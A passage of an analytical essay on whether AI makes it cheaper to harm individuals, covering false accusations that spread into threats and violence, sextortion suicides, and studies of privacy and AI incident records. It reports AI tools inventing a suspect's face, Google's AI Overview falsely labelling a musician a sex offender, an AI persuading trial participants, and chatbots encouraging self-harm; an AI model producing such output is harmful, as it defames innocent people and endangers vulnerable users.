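The least certain part is how far AI could raise *a*. The AI in Gressel and colleagues' trial got people to install an app, but agreeing to hurt a stranger is a much larger request, and researchers couldn't ethically test it. The nearest evidence comes from the GRIMM cases, where recruiters have talked teenagers into shootings by message. But those recruiters had the help of gangs that could supply a gun, a driver and a threat, so the messages don't account for all of their success.

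The sceptics are right that the need for someone nearby holds back physical harm more than it does a smear or a fraud. Besa Mafia's customers had motive and money, but they failed because they had no one they could trust to act. Gangs have found such people through chat groups. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that many limits on AI lie outside the system, as a locked door does. That is less reassuring when the limit is whether a 16-year-old in debt agrees to act, because someone can persuade him.

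## How one kind of harm leads to another

The four kinds of harm are connected, so someone who can't injure a target directly may be able to start with a harm that takes less access. For example, a stranger sometimes believes a false accusation and attacks the person accused. The accuser doesn't have to hire anyone, whereas Besa Mafia's customers paid for an attacker and never got one.

### The cheapest route

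The cost of a harm to the attacker is the cost of the cheapest route to it, which needn't be the most direct one. If one attempt by a given route costs c and causes the harm with probability p, the attacker needs 1/p attempts on average, so:

Cost of the harm = the lowest c/p among all the routes to it

An attacker who wants a woman to lose $50,000 could try to empty her bank account, but would have to get past fraud checks and refund rules. The attacker could instead make her lose a job that pays $50,000 a year, a loss her bank won't refund, just by getting her employer to believe something terrible about her.

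Indirect routes tend to be quick to try and unlikely to work, so dividing by p matters a lot. In the made-up example, AI cut the attack to 1.2 hours without the 200-hour physical step, but the attack with that step still took 201.2. If one smear in 100 ended in physical injury, the indirect route would average 120 hours per injury, less than the direct route. At one in 1,000, it would average 1,200 hours, far more than the direct route. The rule therefore weakens the access argument only where one harm leads to another fairly often.

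### From a false accusation to threats and violence

On 7 January 2026 an immigration agent shot and killed Renee Nicole Good in Minneapolis. The agents wore masks, so people asked AI tools to show the gunman's face, and the tools generated a fictitious one. The picture circulated with the name Steve Grove, and it was not immediately clear where the name came from, according to WUFT (2026).

At least two men with that name drew public anger, though neither was connected to the shooting. One was the publisher of the Minnesota Star Tribune. The other owned a gun shop in Missouri and, as PolitiFact (2026) noted, happened to resemble the invented face. He woke to find his personal and business Facebook pages full of accusations. Misbar (2026) reports that he also faced threats and that Meta shut down his Facebook account.

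After the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025, people online used real photographs, not invented ones, to falsely accuse a paralegal in Washington state and a retired banker in Canada. The paralegal received threats and the banker's daughter received abusive messages, according to TRT World's *Charlie Kirk shooting sparks false accusations, victims fear retaliation*.

None of these people seems to have been physically harmed, but the French teacher Samuel Paty was. In October 2020 a pupil at his school near Paris told her father, Brahim Chnina, that Paty had told Muslim pupils to leave before he showed cartoons of the Prophet Muhammad. She had not been at the lesson. Chnina posted videos criticising Paty, and an Islamist activist, Abdelhakim Sefrioui, helped lead the online campaign. On 16 October an 18-year-old named Abdoullakh Anzorov murdered Paty near the school.

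Sefrioui told investigators that he had wanted only "administrative sanctions", according to Free Malaysia Today's *French court hands down heavy sentences in teacher beheading trial* (2024). If that is true, he meant the campaign to damage Paty's career, but it ended in Paty's death. In March 2026 an appeal court sentenced Sefrioui to 15 years and Chnina to ten. Boursorama's *Les auteurs de la "fatwa numérique" contre Samuel Paty de nouveau condamnés* reports that Sefrioui will appeal again.

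AI played no part in Paty's murder, which still required physical access. Anzorov had to get to the school, where pupils allegedly pointed Paty out to him for a promised €300 to €350, according to DW. But the men who started the campaign against Paty didn't have to arrange any of this, because Anzorov did it himself.

### One person in a large audience

At the first trial, the prosecutor accused Chnina and Sefrioui of "lighting thousands of fuses online". Simple probability shows why a large audience is dangerous even if almost everyone in it is harmless. If N people see an accusation and each has a chance q of attacking the target, the chance that at least one of them does is:

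P = 1 − (1 − q)ᴺ

With an illustrative audience of 300,000 and a q of one in 100 million, P is about 0.3%. The table varies audience size and q, and the values of q are guesses.

| People who see it | q = 1 in 1 billion | q = 1 in 100 million | q = 1 in 10 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300,000 | 0.03% | 0.3% | 3% |
| 2 million | 0.2% | 2% | 18% |

Real audiences can be this large. One post with the invented face of the Minneapolis agent got more than 1.3 million views, according to The Straits Times' *After Minneapolis shooting, social media became flooded with AI fabrications*. Four AI-generated falsehoods about the shooting together got 4.24 million views. Some people will have been counted more than once, so the number of viewers was smaller.

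Nobody knows q, and single cases are weak evidence about it. The Pikesville recording got nearly two million views and brought Eiswert death threats, but no one is known to have attacked him. If two million different people had heard it and q had been one in 670,000, there would have been a 95% chance of at least one attack. His case is therefore some evidence that q is lower than that, but it doesn't favor one column of the table over another. Police were also guarding his house, which presumably deterred some people.

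The formula treats everyone as equally dangerous, but some people are more dangerous than others. When the chances are small, P is roughly the sum of everyone's individual q, so ten people with a chance of one in 10,000 each would add 0.1 percentage points to P, a third as much as the whole audience of 300,000. AI-generated videos of a mosque's demolition led to clashes in the Indian city of Ujjain, and the Free Press Journal's *The Ugly Side Of AI* (2026) argues that such a fake only has to reach the right group of anxious people. The Ujjain videos didn't single out one person, but an accusation that did could spread through a group like that too. The formula also assumes that people decide independently, whereas people in such a group encourage each other.

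### From a false accusation to lost work

An accuser who wants to make someone lose work may need to convince only one person, because an employer or client can already end the arrangement. In the formula, N can be 1 if q is large.

The Canadian fiddler Ashley MacIsaac was due to play a concert for the Sipekne'katik First Nation on 19 December 2025. Google's AI Overview, a summary that appears above search results, wrongly described him as a sex offender. According to CKOM, the convictions it falsely listed included sexual assault and luring a child over the internet. *Ashley MacIsaac Files Lawsuit Against Google For AI Overview Inaccuracy* (Stoddard, 2026) reports his account that the First Nation cancelled the concert after members of the public complained, citing the summary. The First Nation later apologised and admitted it had relied on incorrect information from an AI-assisted search.

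MacIsaac sued Google for $1.5 million. Search Engine Journal's *Google Sued For AI Overview Misinformation* described the case as a possible test of how courts treat liability for false AI statements. But he dropped the suit in July 2026 (Powless, 2026, *Nova Scotia musician Ashley MacIsaac pulls Google defamation lawsuit*), so no court ruled on his claims.

Nobody was trying to hurt MacIsaac, and a deliberate attacker might struggle to get a lie into Google's summary, where people are inclined to trust it. But Darien's clip came from an unknown email account, and Eiswert still lost his post within a day. Both organisations acted before anyone had established whether the accusation was true, perhaps because both were responsible for other people's safety. There seem to be no figures on how often people lose work because of false accusations.

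### Suicides after sextortion

Some young people have died by suicide after extortionists threatened to publish sexual images of them. Between October 2021 and March 2023, American federal agencies received over 13,000 reports of financially motivated sextortion of minors. The reports involved at least 12,600 victims, mostly boys, and at least 14 suicides, according to NPR Illinois (2024).

That is about one death for every 900 known victims, but it isn't a reliable estimate of the risk. Police are more likely to learn of a case that ended in a death than one a child kept secret, which would make the rate too high. Families may also never connect some deaths with extortion, which would make it too low.

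NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report* says that at least three dozen American teenage boys are known to have died after financial sextortion. The Associated Press (AP) dates these deaths from 2021 onwards. Reports are still rising. According to AP, NCMEC had received more than 40,000 by August 2026, compared with about 50,000 in all of 2025.

At least one person has died after extortionists threatened to release AI-generated sexual images of him. Eli Heacock, a 16-year-old from Kentucky, died in February 2025 after they demanded $3,000. His family told LEX 18 that the extortion took 20 minutes and 150 messages (*Glasgow parents sound alarm on sextortion after losing their 16-year-old son*). Police have made no arrests.

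Suicide rarely has a single cause. *Sextortion*, a review of earlier research, links victimisation to depression and anxiety but finds it unclear which came first. Thorn, a child-protection charity, surveyed 1,200 people aged 13 to 20. Of the sextortion victims among them, 15% said they had harmed themselves in response, as did 28% of the LGBTQ+ victims. Because the victims themselves gave sextortion as the reason, these figures are better evidence of a causal link than a correlation would be, though young people who were already struggling may have been more likely to respond in this way.

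The need for someone to be nearby did not protect the victims in these cases. Their deaths are a serious exception to the argument that distance keeps people safe from fatal harm.

### What the attacker cannot control

The sceptic can accept all of this and still reply that it is a poor way to injure a chosen person. The attacker can't control whether or when the second harm happens, or what form it takes. If the chance of success is 0.3%, 997 of every 1,000 attempts fail, and each failure leaves a public accusation that police may be able to trace. The harm can also reach the wrong person, as it did with both Groves.

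Paty's murder is only a partial answer. The prosecutor told the court that "nobody is saying that they wanted Samuel Paty to die". Chnina also had more contact with the killer than someone who only posts a video, since the two spoke by phone nine times in four days. Such contact may give a campaigner more influence over what happens, but it also leaves more evidence for investigators.

The sceptic is right about an attacker who wants one particular person physically attacked. The sceptic's argument is weaker when the aim is to make the person lose work, because the attacker can often tell who makes that decision and approach them directly. Extortionists have little control over what a frightened victim does, but most of them want money rather than the victim's death.

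The fact that nobody chose the victim or the moment hardly changes the public's total risk. If 1,000 people a year faced an accusation like the one in the example, there would be three attacks a year on average, and a 95% chance of at least one. The expected number of attacks is roughly q times the total audience, so AI could raise it only by making accusations more convincing or by drawing attention away from harmless material. Producing more accusations for the same people to read would not be enough.

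Control also matters less to an attacker who would settle for any serious harm. A smear is very unlikely to get its target physically attacked, but it could well bring threats, months of fear or the loss of a job, which may be enough for someone with a grudge. The objection doesn't apply when nobody intends the harm, as with Google's summary of MacIsaac.

Courts can punish people for consequences they didn't plan. Gavin Guffey, a 17-year-old from South Carolina, died in July 2022 after a man posing as a college student extorted him. The man agreed to plead guilty to charges including cyberstalking resulting in death and could face 15 to 30 years in prison, according to AP's *As sextortion cases surge, a family mourning their son seeks to protect*. Nigeria had extradited him in what AP calls a rare joint operation, so most extortionists abroad probably face a lower risk of punishment.

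### Breaking the links

An employer can keep an accusation from leading directly to lost work by waiting for verification. Canada's sex offender registry isn't open to the public, but the Sipekne'katik First Nation could have asked MacIsaac for a police record check. Waiting is risky if the accusation is true, especially when children might be in danger. Paid leave or a postponed concert limits that risk without treating the accusation as proven. These measures work less well when verification takes months, as it did in Pikesville.

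Police can protect the person an accusation names, even though they can't investigate all 300,000 people who saw it. A guard at the door lowers q for the whole audience at once, which is a good reason to treat online threats as warnings before anyone commits violence. Eiswert had officers at his house within 22 hours. Paty had no such protection, and Imaz Press' *Procès Paty en appel* reports that his colleagues told the appeal court they regretted not driving him home that day.

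Police cannot guard everyone who receives abuse, so somebody has to pick out the urgent cases. The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children does this for reports of child exploitation. It received 21.3 million reports in 2025 and escalated more than 53,000 of them, or about one in 400, as urgent or involving a child in imminent danger. No comparable system seems to exist for adults whom a crowd has falsely accused.

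Takedown can be too slow to help victims of sextortion. The Take It Down Act gives platforms 48 hours to remove a reported image, but the attack on Eli Heacock lasted 20 minutes, according to his family.

A case in Noblesville, Indiana, shows what a parent can do in that time. A 15-year-old boy went to his mother in tears and begged her for $300, according to WIBC's *'I'm Going to Ruin Your Life'*. An extortionist had turned an innocent selfie into explicit fakes, then sent him screenshots that seemed to show the fakes on his relatives' Instagram accounts. A parental limit on the boy's debit card blocked his attempt to pay. His mother took his phone, answered the extortionist's call herself and checked the relatives' accounts, where nothing had appeared. She said he was visibly relieved when he found out.

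The boy's decision to tell her made the rest possible. NCMEC offers support to victims and their families (NCMEC, 2026). In the United States, anyone in a suicidal crisis can call or text 988.

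## What incident records show about the resources each harm takes

Most of the evidence so far comes from single cases and experiments, and people can usually find a case that supports their thesis. Incident collections that researchers assembled for another purpose are a useful check. If the access argument is right about effort, a smear should take the fewest resources and a physical attack the most. In the privacy incidents that Veitch and colleagues studied, the order is closer to the reverse.

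### From news articles to attacks

The researchers searched six American, British and Australian news outlets for articles from 2024 containing the words "privacy" or "surveillance". They kept 178 articles in which someone was harmed because they lost control of personal information. These articles described 257 incidents. One incident can lead to several harms, so they counted each path from the victim's data to a harm as a separate attack, for a total of 341.

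They then coded the attacker's power, meaning the resources the attack required, as low, medium or high. Low power means the resources of an average person, medium means more resources than the victim has, and high means the resources of a government or a large company.

| Harm | Attacks | Usual power | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychological | 135 | Low | Online harassment, stalking with GPS trackers |
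| Sexual imagery without consent | 108 | Low | Hidden cameras, "nudification" apps, sextortion |
| Economic | 33 | Medium | Dismissal after workplace surveillance, higher insurance premiums, scams |
| Reputational | 31 | Medium or high | Public shaming, prosecution |
| Physical | 18 | Low | Partner violence, suicides after sextortion |

An attack that caused two harms appears in both rows, and the study lists ten arrests separately from the 18 physical attacks. Veitch and colleagues warn that their counts do not represent the rates of these harms. The rules for including articles would by themselves distort a comparison, because an article about a smear had to state a harm to be included, but an article about sexual imagery did not.

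Only 21.2% of the attacks had victims who were well known or doing something noticeable, such as going to a protest. Mass surveillance and targeted advertising required medium or high power but generally didn't single anyone out.

### Why physical harm looks cheap and reputational harm expensive

Most of the physical cases differed from the attacks by strangers that the sceptics have in mind. A violent partner is already close to the victim, and an extortionist whose victim dies by suicide doesn't need to be nearby. An average person could do either, but these cases don't show that a stranger with so few resources could get near a target and attack.

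The reputational cases differ from the expected kind in the opposite direction, because they include prosecutions that relied on facial recognition or DNA matches, which take the resources of a state. Veitch and colleagues also excluded disinformation, so the sample leaves out some of the ways to damage a reputation that take the fewest resources. A fabrication like the Pikesville recording, for example, would probably not have qualified.

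A coding rule may widen the gap. The study defines the attacker as the last party to handle the victim's data, even if that party meant no harm. Uber Eats therefore counts as one of the attackers in an incident where a Call of Duty player obtained a teenager's IP address, found out where he lived and posted the address for other players. Some of them harassed him, and he had to pay for food they repeatedly had delivered to his house.

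The researchers also gave large social media platforms a high power rating. If a man humiliates his former girlfriend on Facebook, the attack could be recorded as high-power even though he needed only a phone. The platform rating can't be the whole explanation, because plenty of harassment also happens on large platforms, and psychological harm was still mostly rated low-power.

The bigger problem with using these results against the sceptics is that resources and access are different. A husband can read his wife's messages with few resources because her phone is on the kitchen table, but you can't infer from his low rating what a stranger would need.

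The study also makes attacks look easier because it covers only technology that worked as its makers intended, and leaves out data breaches, malware and software bugs. It therefore omits any attacker who had to exploit a flaw to break into the victim's accounts.

### Attackers who already know the victim

The sample still supports the conclusion that many attackers already have access. It includes domestic abusers who followed their partners with AirTags and used smart home devices against them. Tracking a partner uses the same function as finding a lost suitcase, so better security doesn't necessarily help.

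Veitch and colleagues looked for ways to prevent the harms without stopping people from using the technology. They set aside 163 of the 257 incidents, almost always because somebody was using the technology for a purpose that was itself harmful, such as stalking or mass surveillance. In 59 of the other 94, they found that a technical or regulatory change could have prevented the harm completely. These changes often restricted what the service provider wanted to do, which may be why the provider hadn't adopted them.

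Official statistics also suggest that attackers often know their victims. According to the US Bureau of Justice Statistics, someone the victim knew committed 76% of murders of women and girls in 2021, and 56% of murders of men and boys. In its surveys of stalking, roughly 70% of victims knew their stalker. Police are less likely to solve killings by strangers, so the murder figures depend partly on how statisticians treat unsolved cases, but that effect is too small to account for the pattern.

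Suppose a woman knows 500 people in a country of 330 million. By the bureau's figure, the average person she knows is about two million times as likely to kill her as the average stranger.

No equally good national figure seems to exist for fabricated sexual images. Raza (2026), in *The Deepfakes We Missed*, argues that images made by peers, such as classmates and coworkers, are the largest deepfake harm by number of victims. In South Korea's 2024 school deepfake scandal, which involved more than 500 schools and thousands of victims, over 80% of the suspects police identified were minors. This suggests that schoolmates were often responsible, although a suspect's age doesn't prove that he knew the victim. Raza also relies on the Internet Watch Foundation's counts of AI abuse videos, but these don't show who made the videos.

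If Raza is right, researchers working on deepfake detection have mostly focused on a different kind of attacker. Of 389 papers on detecting particular kinds of deepfake, 71% dealt with videos of public figures, and only one dealt with intimate images made by peers.

Strangers may leave a person alone because they have no motive, as with the Pikesville principal, rather than because they lack access, and the statistics on murder and stalking can't separate the two explanations. Fraud is a partial test, because a thief can want anybody's money. Organised investment fraudsters and sextortionists have usually never met their victims, so large numbers of strangers do attack when they have a motive and a way to send a message.

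### What AI adds for an insider and for a stranger

The invented figures below assume that an attack needs both access and skill, and that AI raises an attacker's chance of having enough skill from 20% to 80%. In the last row, AI also helps a stranger find and contact the target.

| Attacker | Chance of access | Success without AI | Success with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insider | 90% | 18% | 72% |
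| Stranger, help with skill only | 1% | 0.2% | 0.8% |
| Stranger, help with access too | 1%, rising to 5% | 0.2% | 4% |

AI raises an insider's chance of success by 54 percentage points, which quadruples it, and a stranger's by at most 3.8 points, a 20-fold increase. For a target with one enemy, the insider is clearly the greater worry. But if 100 strangers were willing to try for every insider, AI would add about seven times as many successful attacks by strangers as by insiders. Which group matters more therefore depends largely on how many strangers have a reason to try.

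How much AI helps an insider also depends on whether the insider lacked the skill to cause the harm. In Almendralejo, Spain, in 2023, pupils used a commercial app to turn ordinary photographs of female classmates into nude images, then shared them in group chats. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses this case as one of its worked examples. The pupils already had the photographs and the audience, and the app supplied the editing skill. Darien, as a member of staff at Pikesville, was in a similar position. But a man who beats his partner doesn't lack any skill that AI could supply.

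If a person has a public photograph and an account that accepts messages from anyone, a stranger can have nearly the same chance as a classmate of getting the access needed to target them with fabricated images.

### Two other records of AI harm

Jiao and colleagues coded 1,331 AI incidents involving children from three public databases. Harm to dignity and identity, mainly sexualisation and sexual exploitation, was the most common harm to individual children, with 475 incidents. Psychological harm followed with 409. There were 85 incidents of physical harm, nine of financial harm and one of reputational harm.

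The low count for reputational harm largely reflects how incidents were coded. Each incident received only one code for harm to the individual, so a fake nude that ruined a girl's standing at school counted as a harm to dignity. Reputational harm appeared 105 times under a separate code for wider social effects. The financial count may be low partly because most children don't have much money to steal.

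The two studies define physical harm differently. When an AI weapons detector at a Baltimore-area high school mistook a bag of chips for a gun, armed police handcuffed the student. Jiao and colleagues coded this as a loss of autonomy because nobody was injured, while Veitch and colleagues treat an arrest as physical harm. Both count suicide as physical harm, so neither set of physical cases consists only of assaults.

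Malicious use was the main cause of 228 of the 1,331 incidents, or 17%. More often, a company or school had put a system somewhere unsuitable for children. Jiao and colleagues call their findings about causes provisional, because their coders agreed only moderately. Still, many of these children came to harm without an attacker, and an argument about attackers' access doesn't apply to those cases.

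Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Move Fast and Mend Things*, studied Reddit posts instead of news reports. They used a language model to pick out 575,000 posts about AI harms from 5.7 million written between January 2025 and June 2026. The model classified 82,024 posts as psychological distress, but about half of those expressed anxiety about AI itself, such as fear of losing a career. Another 8,477 were about grief over a chatbot companion that a company had changed or withdrawn. These are real complaints, but they aren't evidence that anyone targeted the people who wrote them.

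Rowe and colleagues found nearly as many posts about deepfakes and similar abuse (14,929) as about fraud, scams and impersonation (16,076). In the news sample, sexual imagery outnumbered economic harm by more than three to one, even though the economic category included lost jobs as well as scams. The samples differ in many ways, but one likely reason for the different ratios is that editors find a school deepfake scandal more newsworthy than another case of stolen savings.

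Reddit data is also distorted, because its users are disproportionately young, male, American and highly educated, and a post can describe a fear or someone else's experience. In a sample the researchers checked, about 30% of the posts their filter had flagged were not about AI harm.

### What never reaches a record

*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) describes six filters between a harm and a public database. Somebody must notice the harm, recognise that AI was involved and make a record. The record must then reach someone who reports it, the database must pick up the report, and the report must fit the database's definitions.

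Differences at each filter multiply. If one kind of harm has a 90% chance of passing each of the six filters, 53% of cases reach the database. If another kind has a 50% chance at each filter, fewer than 2% do. The first would then look 34 times as common as the second, even if both happened equally often.

One reason for such differences is that some victims stay silent. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that embarrassment or fear of further harm can stop people from reporting AI-enabled fraud or abuse. If a boy pays an extortionist and tells nobody, his case will be missing from the incident records.

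A rising incident count can also mislead, because use may be growing faster than harm. Mengesha and colleagues estimated that chatbots encouraged self-harm, or failed to discourage it, in about 2.4 million conversations with American users seeking support in 2024 and 4 million in 2025. Matching entries in the AI Incident Database rose from two to 12. But the number of conversations in which users sought this support tripled, from 4 million to 12 million, so the share that went badly fell from 60% to about a third. The estimates are rough because they apply OpenAI's figures to every company's chatbots.

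The most serious gap for the access argument is that incident records omit failed attempts. If 1,000 strangers each tried to hurt someone and 1% succeeded, while 20 former partners tried and half succeeded, a database would list ten cases of each. It would not show that the former partners were 50 times as likely to succeed. Mengesha and colleagues could not classify trends in cyber-attacks and deepfake scams, partly because attackers don't announce themselves and failed attacks go unreported.

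The Besa Mafia messages are valuable because they are one of the few records of people who tried to have somebody killed and mostly failed. Mengesha and colleagues recommend surveys for harms that are very common or too private to report, and a survey could also ask about failed attempts. It would pick up scam calls that people hung up on, but would miss attempts the target never noticed, such as those by a stalker who never found their address.
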